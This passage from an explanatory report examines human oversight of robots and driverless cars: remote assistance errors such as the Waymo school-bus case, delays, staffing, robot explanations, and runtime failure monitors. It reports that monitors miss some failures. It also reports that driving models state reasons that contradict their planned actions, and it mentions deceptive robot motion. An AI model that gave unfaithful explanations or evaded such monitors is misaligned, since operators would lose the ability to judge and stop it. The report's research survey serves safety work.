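A remote assistant usually knows less about the situation than an operator who has been watching, because the assistant joins only when a vehicle asks for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff supply human judgement in situations such as an unusual road closure. Waymo replied that its agents do not monitor particular cars. They receive a request, typically deal with it in seconds, and return to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

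One of these exchanges went wrong in Austin, Texas, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on Monday, 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop because nothing divided the road.

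An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

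The question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who recognised the bus but could not see its lights might answer "No". Separate questions would have shown which part the agent doubted, and an answer such as "can't tell" would have been a reason for the car to keep waiting. The NTSB has not said whether the agent had that option.

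It also has not published what the agent saw. It was a clear day, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. But flashing lights can look dark in a still picture taken between flashes, and the cars passing beside the bus may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent might also have seen other drivers go past and concluded that the bus was not loading. These are guesses until the investigation is complete.

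The agent may have felt some pressure to answer quickly. Waymo measures its agents by how often they are correct and how long they take. It also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which should encourage care. But an agent who is unsure needs to know that taking another ten seconds while the car is stationary will not count against them.

A second check could have caught the mistake. Waymo told Markey that its cars can reject an agent's advice. That protection is weak when the car requests help with a fact it can't determine confidently itself. A car can easily reject a suggested path with a cyclist in it, because its own sensors have detected the cyclist. In Austin, the car had no confident reading of the signals to check the agent's answer against.

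The car could still have treated the two answers differently, because a mistaken "No" could have sent it into a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps another minute. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "No", or make the car wait until its own cameras detected the stop arms folding or the bus driving away. The second rule would be safer, because two agents looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

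The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely cause. The agent worked in Michigan, while the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

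Waymo's cars had passed school buses before for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the earlier incidents to a software fault. After a car stopped for a bus, the software could classify the car as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating 3,067 vehicles in November 2025, two months before the agent's wrong answer.

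In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, though a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Nobody has published how many of the school bus incidents involved a remote agent.

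### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

A picture takes time to reach a remote assistant, and the reply takes time to return. Markey's office published the delays that companies reported. The table shows these delays and how far a vehicle would travel during each one at 56 kilometres per hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance travelled |
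|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 | 1.6–2.2 m |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 3.1 m |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | 3.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 | 4.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 5.2 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 7.8 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case delay. That matters particularly for Aurora, whose trucks use freeways. At 105 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels almost 15 metres in half a second.

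These delays cover one direction only. If Waymo's messages take 250 milliseconds each way, a moving car travels 7.8 metres between capturing a picture and receiving a reply, even if the operator responds instantly. The delay can differ between the two directions. Motional's replies take only 80 milliseconds, so its round trip takes 380 milliseconds, in which the car travels 5.9 metres.

People's response time is much longer than the network delay. Drivers in the takeover studies needed about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car at this speed would travel 42 metres. Adding half a second for the network brings the total to about 50 metres. Moving Waymo's overseas agents to the United States would shorten that by about 3 metres. The extra delay, which Markey's office treats as a serious risk, makes little difference for a moving car because no remote assistant could prevent a collision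 three seconds away. The vehicle has to do that itself, and both Waymo and Zoox told Markey that their vehicles are designed to.

Waymo's figures for message delay are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and it did not give a worst case. Waymo instructs its agents to escalate when delays are long, and its cars are designed to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection.

Delay is more dangerous when a person steers the vehicle remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car as a last resort, from a standstill and at up to 16 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the speed limit offers some protection even though Tesla has not disclosed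 its delay.

A stationary vehicle can also receive an outdated answer. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 9 metres in the three seconds it might take an agent to look at a picture and reply that the road is clear. The vehicle should therefore check its own sensors again before it moves, as a robot should after a pause. After a collision, sensors may not be enough. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. The Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it, so this design is safe only if the car can first reliably rule out that someone is there.

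Operators can allow for a delay if they know about it. A frozen video of the warehouse robot looks like a live video of a robot standing still, so the screen should show the age of each picture and dim it when it is too old to use. The countdown should also subtract the delay. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the operator of the robot backing towards the rack would have 2.9 seconds to decide instead of 3.4.

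### How many robots one person can help

Companies rarely want one operator for every robot. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood devised a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many robots one person can manage. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then spends helping it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

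If a robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can help nine others before it needs help again, giving a fan-out of 10.

The estimate assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, several may need help at once, and the operator needs time to understand each new situation. Bahodi and colleagues report that when Mary Cummings and colleagues added these waiting times to the estimate, the number of vehicles one person could manage fell by 36% to 67%. That would reduce the fan-out of 10 to between three and six.

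Better displays can raise fan-out by helping operators understand a robot's situation faster. If an operator has to open three camera views to find out why the warehouse robot stopped, the interaction time may double before they have done anything useful. But a display that speeds up answers by hiding detail can produce mistakes like the one in Austin.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, including agents on the emergency team. The cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

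A fan-out of 43 requires a neglect time 42 times the interaction time. If an agent spent 10 seconds on each request, a car could ask for help every seven minutes on average. At 30 seconds per request, it could ask only every 21 minutes. These limits leave no time for breaks or queues, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Waymo says most requests need no answer, because the car resolves the problem before an agent replies. Outsiders can't check whether 70 agents are enough, because none of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles receive human help.

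Fan-out also means something different here than in the Aalborg experiment, where people had to notice straying robots, because Waymo's agents only answer requests. If a car makes a mistake without detecting anything unusual, it won't request help and no agent will be watching. An agent can prevent a needless halt by telling the car to proceed, but has little chance of stopping a car that fails to halt when it should.

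### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car would sometimes ask an agent to confirm that this was the safest choice. So many cars asked at once that requests piled up, and some cars waited in already crowded streets.

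A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If 70 agents each took 15 seconds per request, they could answer 280 a minute. They would easily keep up with 200 requests a minute, but at 400 the queue would grow by 120 a minute, and a car joining it after ten minutes would wait more than four minutes. These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published the real ones.

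Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. That works when cars run into trouble independently, because their requests are usually spread out over time. In a power cut, hundreds of cars hit the same problem at once, and each waiting car can create a new one. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if agents deal with each car separately.

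Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It also began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Removing them should shorten the queue, but the car must then handle each junction correctly without a person checking.

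Another option is to let one person answer for many cars. An agent could confirm that the lights were out across a district, and every car there could treat them as four-way stops. This would take seconds instead of hours of combined work, but a wrong answer would affect the whole district. The answer should therefore cover only the power cut, which the cars share, and each car should still check for pedestrians and traffic at its own junction.

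Zoox told Markey that it watches how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A warehouse could use a similar rule. If a leaking pipe made ten robots put down their boxes in the same aisle, the operator should receive one alert listing all ten, with the robots nearest to people at the top. The system should also stop sending robots into that aisle until someone has checked the floor.

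## Whether explanations help the operator judge

Suppose the warehouse robot puts its box down and its screen shows "wet floor detected ahead". This explanation of the robot's action may help the operator tell its right actions from its wrong ones, which is what a decision to halt mostly depends on. It may also help them predict what the robot will do, for instance that it will avoid the next wet patch too. Prediction helps with the decision to halt when the expected movement is itself dangerous, such as reversing into the forklift lane. The explanation may also make the operator trust the robot more, which helps only if the robot is reliable.

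Many studies measure trust or approval. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more. In *REX* (2024), Lee, Praveena and Mutlu asked 162 people to read stories about a household robot that could not carry out a request and did something else instead. Trust and satisfaction were highest when the robot gave its reasons, and 93% of responses described the fullest explanation as helpful. One participant concluded that the robot had acted deliberately and that "the fault was not on the robot". An operator who likewise sees a robot's retreat from glare as deliberate, and not as a fault, will let it continue.

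### A scout with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) measured decisions as well as trust, using data from 202 people who worked online with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for danger. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one that sometimes called a dangerous building safe because its faulty camera missed gunmen. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

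| What the robot added to its verdict | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 |
| Chemical sensor and camera readings | 74.0% | 43.0% | 4.28 |
| The same readings plus a microphone's | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 |
| Its confidence in the verdict | 91.9% | 97.0% | 6.15 |

The first two readings didn't help, because they gave a participant who suspected the camera nothing to check it against. The microphone provided a check, because it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera had detected nobody. The confidence figure also helped, because conflicting readings lowered it. But participants couldn't tell from it that the camera was broken, and those who received it still felt they understood how the robot made its decisions.

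Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to 6.46, the average for the faultless one. Measuring only trust would have shown little difference between a robot that missed gunmen and one that never did.

Wang and colleagues generated the confidence figures from the same probabilities that produced the robot's verdicts, and a learned policy may not provide figures as reliable. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations, so people who found the messages tiresome may be missing from the results.

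### Legible movement

A robot's movement can also show what it is doing. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* distinguishes legible movement from predictable movement. A movement is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect it. Suppose the warehouse robot is heading for the left of two neighbouring loading bays. The predictable route is a straight line, but for most of the way it could lead to either bay. A legible route would swing left early to show which bay the robot is heading for.

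*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a movement made its goal clearer only up to a limit, beyond which people became confused and less confident about what the robot intended. A movement exaggerated to inform the operator can therefore seem unfamiliar itself.

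*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that legible and predictable motion improved performance, trust and comfort when people and a robot worked together on a physical task. But a goal or a displayed path can be clear and still be wrong. Dragan also extended the method to deceptive motion, so a clear movement may not show the robot's real goal.

### Critical states

An operator can also learn beforehand where a robot's judgement is poor. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from the observation that in most situations it matters little what a robot does next. On an empty motorway, a car can drift slightly left or right without consequence. If the car in front brakes hard, only a few actions avoid a crash. This is a critical state, and the researchers identify such states from the policy's own estimates:

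max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. The maximum and the average cover all available actions, and t is a threshold the designer chooses. A large difference between them means acting at random would be much worse than acting well.

Sixty people compared two policies for a simulated car. The two crashed about equally often, but the less-trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw what each policy did in ten of its critical states, another watched a minute of each policy's driving, and the rest saw randomly chosen moments. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the less-trained policy. Their answers to questions about trust showed the same tendency, but not significantly.

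This is evidence that an explanation can help people tell better behaviour from worse, and the operator doesn't have to spend time reading it once the robot is moving. But the operator has to know the job well and notice what is missing from ten pictures. In an earlier test with the video game Pong, almost half of the people who had seen a policy handle critical moments correctly still wanted to take over at a similar moment.

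The warehouse robot's supplier could show new operators what the robot does at a blind corner, beside a puddle and on sunlit concrete. If the robot treats sunlit concrete as critical and retreats, the operators will know about the problem before it happens in the aisle.

### Closing the gap between two models

An operator may find a good plan strange because their map of the building is out of date. In model reconciliation, the robot explains its plan by correcting the operator's model. It looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the operator's model too. If the operator's map shows a clear aisle and the robot's shows a spill, telling the operator about the spill is enough to explain the box on the floor.

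*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a 2018 study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, tested whether explanations help people judge a robot's plans. Its 27 participants judged a search robot's routes through a damaged building. They earned 50 points for correctly identifying a route as the best one or only a workable one, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation answered correctly, and most participants agreed that their trust had grown.

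The researchers warned participants of a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that the robot could not follow, but the set contained no such routes. The study shows that people can recognise sound plans, but it didn't test whether they would catch an impossible one. The method also assumes that the person's model, rather than the robot's, needs correcting. If the warehouse robot has mistaken glare for liquid, the smallest correction tells the operator about a spill that doesn't exist.

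The robot could avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, but that can make its routes much less efficient. In the study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 units and took an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the person's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16 units, nearly three times as high.

### Adding what the robot would have done otherwise

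A counterfactual statement describes what a robot would have done if something had been different. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days to start conversations with passers-by. The robot then showed people a picture of the scene, explained whom it had addressed, and asked them to predict its choice in a slightly different scene. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1.

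The 30 people who received no reason averaged 0.06, while those who received a short reason, such as "because they were looking at me", averaged 0.23. When the robot also said whom it would have addressed otherwise, the average fell to 0.03. Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence gave people too much to take in, or made them think the robot really preferred someone else. All of these scores are low, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 7% of the variation, so even the short reason helped only modestly.

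### Warning before a failure or explaining it afterwards

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to put a screw into a tray. Something went wrong each time, and the robot gave one of three kinds of message. The simplest was "I could not complete my task". In the second, the robot named the step that had failed, after the failure. In the third, it named a condition for success as soon as it detected that the condition no longer held. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

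| Cause | Bare message | Failed step, afterwards | Broken condition, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% correct | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

A true but incomplete reason sometimes misled people. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who learned only which step had failed thought the bin held screws that the robot had overlooked. Someone acting on that belief might clean the camera instead of refilling the bin. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who received only the bare message rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7 on average, although most were wrong in two of the three situations.

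The advance warnings differed from the later messages in both timing and content, so the study can't show which caused the effect. Naming the broken condition probably accounted for much of it, because it told people what to look at. The robot also had a real problem in every video, so nobody had to spot a false warning.

### Explanations in an emergency

Reading an explanation, or listening to one, takes time. In 2020, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in a simulated office (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. An emergency then began, and the robot pointed towards one exit while a crowd ran towards another.

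| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| "... because I am a robot?" | 25% |
| "... because I am an emergency robot?" | 32% |
| "... because I know the closest exit?" | 44% |

The empty reason, "because I am a robot", had no statistically clear effect. Participants could not check the most persuasive message, which was misleading because both exits were equally far away.

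In a second experiment, no more people followed the robot after a 64-word explanation than after a 14-word one, and the longer explanation added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. The warehouse robot in the earlier example would have hit the rack within that time.

The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its length. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, had 60 students steer a real robot around obstacles, half of them with a limit of 70 seconds per obstacle. Under the time limit, students did better with guidance at each step, whether detailed or brief, than with one brief message at the start. This suggests that an explanation should appear together with the action it concerns, although the messages in the study were steering instructions, and 70 seconds is much longer than the few seconds an operator may have with a moving robot.

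### How a fluent explanation can mislead

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's wrong output or leaving it a decision it should not make. Over-reliance resembles the complacency of people who seldom check a reliable machine, but a persuasive explanation can cause it even in someone who is paying attention.

Most of the direct evidence comes from chatbots. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written after the fact to argue for an answer created false trust and made people much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. Similarly,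 a robot's operator who reads a well-written paragraph about slip hazards may feel as sure as if they had checked the floor themselves.

There is some similar evidence from robots. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people tended to believe a family healthcare robot when it contradicted a person's memory, whether the robot was more or less open about how it worked. They most often assumed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something.

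People don't accept every action that a robot explains, though. In one of Lee and colleagues' stories, a robot that could not walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out. About 65% of participants judged this inappropriate, even though the robot had explained itself. They could see for themselves that the dogs might escape and that the house was open to strangers.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, to counter unreasonable doubt without encouraging people to believe everything. This could backfire for a robot's operator, because low trust is sometimes justified. If an operator doubts a warehouse robot because its camera is dirty, a supporting explanation could reassure them when they need to see the floor.

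### Whether the stated reason caused the action

Some learned policies generate a description of the scene, a reason and a plan before they act. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from reasoning that merely improves performance. For example, if a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should drive straight on once the tree is gone, and if it still changes lanes, the tree was not the cause.

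Researchers used an AI model, which they had compared with human judges, to check about 20,000 driving scenes for contradictions between the scene, the stated reason, the chosen manoeuvre and the planned path. A policy trained to imitate recorded driving passed every check in 28% of scenes. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43%, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61%, with path errors about 4% larger. When the researchers edited a falling cyclist into one scene, a leading driving model wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing down. Another policy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

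Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfect consistency between the text and the robot's actions would not prove that the text caused them, because a policy could choose its path separately and produce text that happened to fit. A stronger test is to change the text and see what the robot does.

The results of such tests conflict. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested the robot policy DeepThinkVLA. Removing its reasoning gave conflicting actions in 18.6% of comparisons, and replacing it with gibberish did so in 22.2%, so the text had some influence. But correcting the reasoning did not detectably improve the robot's success. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a much stronger link in another policy. Given a corrupted instruction, that policy regained 47.8 percentage points of its lost success when researchers replaced its reasoning with the text it had produced for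 the correct instruction. Corrupting the reasoning text did the most harm in tasks where only the words determined the goal. This result is therefore less reassuring for the warehouse robot, whose retreat depends on what its cameras detect.

*ARC* (2026) suggests why the text may matter so little. In the models it examined, the part that produces movements attended strongly to the camera image and weakly to the written reasoning. Training on text that linked a cause to its effect and the resulting action increased attention to the reasoning, though attention is only a rough sign of influence. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a small error in a driving model's background text made its planned path unsafe, but its written reasoning stayed correct and so would not have warned an operator.

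Designers can tie the text more closely to the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes software that generates several possible movements and uses another AI model to choose one whose likely outcome matches the written plan. *MolmoAct* (2025) presents a robot model that draws its planned path on the camera image and lets a person steer the robot by editing the line. Both make it easier to know what the robot will do next, but neither shows whether there is a spill.

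An operator can sometimes judge a robot's action without a faithful explanation of it. If the floor really is wet, backing away is sensible whatever caused it. A faithful explanation matters more for predicting what the robot will do next, because a robot that backed away for an unrelated reason may keep reversing long after it is clear of the spill.

### What to show when seconds count

An explanation helps the operator judge a robot's action only if the explanation would look different when the action was wrong. "I put the box down to prevent an accident" reads the same whether the robot saw a spill or mistook glare for one. If the robot instead displays "liquid on floor ahead" next to the camera image, with the suspected patch outlined, the operator can check the image for a spill.

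In the earlier invented example, 80 of 575 unfamiliar actions, or 14%, were wrong. Suppose the robot reports liquid and shows the image in all 575 cases, and the operator sees liquid in 90% of the images when the action is right and mistakenly sees it in 20% of them when the action is wrong.

| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Chance that the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sees liquid | 16 | 445 | 3% |
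| The operator sees no liquid | 64 | 50 | 56% |

A justification that reads the same every time would leave the chance at 14%, but the image can change the decision. The two-legged robot on the ramp had a halting threshold of 42%, so its operator should let it continue at 14% but halt it at 56%. For the warehouse robot, the threshold was about 8% once the calculation included people learning to ignore alarms, so an operator who sees liquid can let the robot carry on. If the threshold is 1%, or someone may be standing behind the robot, both results justify a halt, so the operator should press the button before looking at the image.

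The glare that fools the robot may also fool the operator, because both rely on the same camera. Two images taken a metre apart would help the operator tell glare from a puddle, because glare shifts across the floor as the camera moves and a puddle's edge does not. A second sensor could also help, as the microphone did for the scouting robot. If the camera indicates liquid but a moisture sensor indicates a dry floor, the screen should show both readings rather than a single verdict.

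People also seem to prefer explanations that include the key circumstances behind an action. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) asked people about surprising actions by household robots. Explanations that only named an action scored 1.5 for usefulness on average, while those that included the key circumstances scored about 4.1. These scores reflect opinions, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to stop a robot.

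The message should come from the detection that triggered the retreat, not from a language model that composes a reason afterwards. If a learned policy has no separate detector for wet floors, its developers can edit the liquid out of recorded images and check whether the policy still puts the box down. If it does, the liquid did not cause the retreat, and the screen should not give it as the reason. "Cause unknown" would be more useful, because the operator would then know to judge the robot by its speed, its direction and who is nearby.

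A fuller explanation can wait until the robot has stopped. The operator then has time to describe what they see on the floor before reading the robot's account, so a fluent but mistaken reason is less likely to influence their observations.

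## Robots that detect their own trouble and ask for help

Displays and explanations only help an operator who is looking at the robot. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks a robot while it works, can take over part of the watching by raising an alarm or triggering a stop when the robot seems to be in trouble. If the monitor were good enough, the warehouse operator could do other work until the alarm sounded, but with a poor one the operator would miss failures or spend the day answering false alarms.

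### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What sets it off | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The robot has hardly moved for 12 seconds | A robot moving smoothly the wrong way |
| Novelty detector | The scene is unlike those in successful runs | A failure in a familiar scene |
| Disagreement | The robot's successive plans conflict | A robot that sticks to a bad plan |
| Failure predictor | The policy's internal signals resemble those in failed runs | A kind of failure that looks new from the inside |
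| Video-watching model | The video shows no progress on the task | A failure that happens quickly |

A fixed threshold is easy to build and to understand, but it treats a robot waiting for a forklift like one that is stuck.

A novelty detector compares the robot's camera images, or the numbers a learned policy computes from them, with records of successful runs, and gives a higher score the less they resemble those records. Developers like this method because it needs no examples of failure, which take time to collect and can be dangerous to stage.

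Disagreement monitors compare a robot's successive plans. Many learned policies work out a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. If one plan takes the arm left of a shelf post and the next takes it right, the arm may hit the post. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the overlapping parts differ, relative to the robot's speed, because a small difference matters more during slow, precise work. It also averages this score over time, since a robot that is working properly may change its plan once for a good reason.

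However, a policy can act consistently and still be wrong. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that their disagreement measure caught only 44% of failures in simulated tests where the robots mostly failed without erratic movements. They therefore added a general-purpose AI model, which received a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the robot so far. The combination, called Sentinel, caught 93% of the same failures. When the model received a single picture instead of the video, it classified every run in one test as a failure.

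Failure predictors learn from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. *SAFE* (2025) found that a failing policy's internal signals moved into much the same region whatever the task. In one simulated run, the signals entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. A small network can learn to recognise the region, and checking for it adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's decisions.

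### Choosing when the alarm sounds

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers the alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold so that the rate of one kind of error stays below a stated limit.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes an alarm whose threshold is based on 19 successful runs of each task. The researchers noted the highest score in each run and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

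More generally, with n successful runs and a tolerated false alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth lowest of the recorded scores, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a rate of 5%, k is 95. With ten runs at the same rate, k would be 11, but there are only ten scores. The lowest rate ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

This guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not cover how many failures the monitor will catch, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false.

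Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Their system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold, then acts if only one remains or asks the person to choose if there are several.

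Ren and colleagues set KnowNo's threshold using 400 example scenarios with known right answers, so that the right answer stays on the list as often as the user demands. For a job with several steps, they used the lowest score that any correct step received, so the guarantee covers the whole job. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident, but the robot will then ask more questions. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with.

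The guarantee that the robot will complete its task also assumes that people answer correctly. They can be wrong, as the remote agent in Austin was when answering "No" about a school bus. All these methods also assume that future situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In the surgical example, the twentieth run has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest score only if nothing distinguishes it from the first 19. If the warehouse robot is moved to a building with a shinier floor, every run there may score higher than any of the old ones, even when the robot does its job perfectly.

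### Unfamiliar to the monitor too

Agia and colleagues tested three novelty detectors in a simulation where two robots had to close a box. While the boxes resembled those in the training data, the detectors wrongly flagged only 2% to 5% of the successful runs as failures. The researchers then changed the size and proportions of the boxes. The robots still closed them 41% of the time, but all three detectors flagged every success as a failure.

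The detectors also caught every real failure, but their alarm no longer helped predict failure, because a run had a 59% chance of failing both before and after it sounded. The disagreement measure caught 99% of the failures with the new boxes and wrongly flagged 7% of the successes, so a run it flagged would have about a 95% chance of failing.

A novelty detector therefore makes the same mistake as an operator who treats every unfamiliar action as an error. As a second opinion, it may be worse than useless, because a suspicious operator may take the alarm as confirmation. In the earlier invented example, 80 of 575 unfamiliar actions (14%) were wrong. If a novelty alarm sounds for all 575, the chance that an action is wrong stays at 14%, even if the operator feels surer. Suppose instead that a monitor uses different evidence and sounds for 90% of the wrong actions and 10% of the right ones.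 An alarm then raises the chance of error to 59%, and silence lowers it to 2%.

Real robots have shown the same problem. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe FAIL-Detect, a system whose monitors are trained only on successful runs. One robot had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, and the researchers gave it a green one. Another had to fold a crumpled towel lying beside a blue spatula it had never seen. Most of the monitors did worse in these unfamiliar settings when they used alarm thresholds set in familiar ones, and some flagged nearly every run, successful or not. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so an alarm was sometimes reasonable.

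Thresholds set from successful runs in each new setting worked better. But someone has to collect those runs before the monitor is reliable, and a robot is most likely to need a monitor during its first days in a new place.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a failure predictor like *SAFE* for new settings. They added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train it and set its threshold. This helped on two real-robot policies. With one of them, the monitor's score on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 it would have scored by calling every run a failure.

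In another of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, the robot did tend to fail in unfamiliar scenes, and a novelty detector did well. A sensible use for such a detector is to slow the robot and show the operator what is new, such as a green towel, because the operator can often tell at a glance whether it matters.

### How good the monitors are

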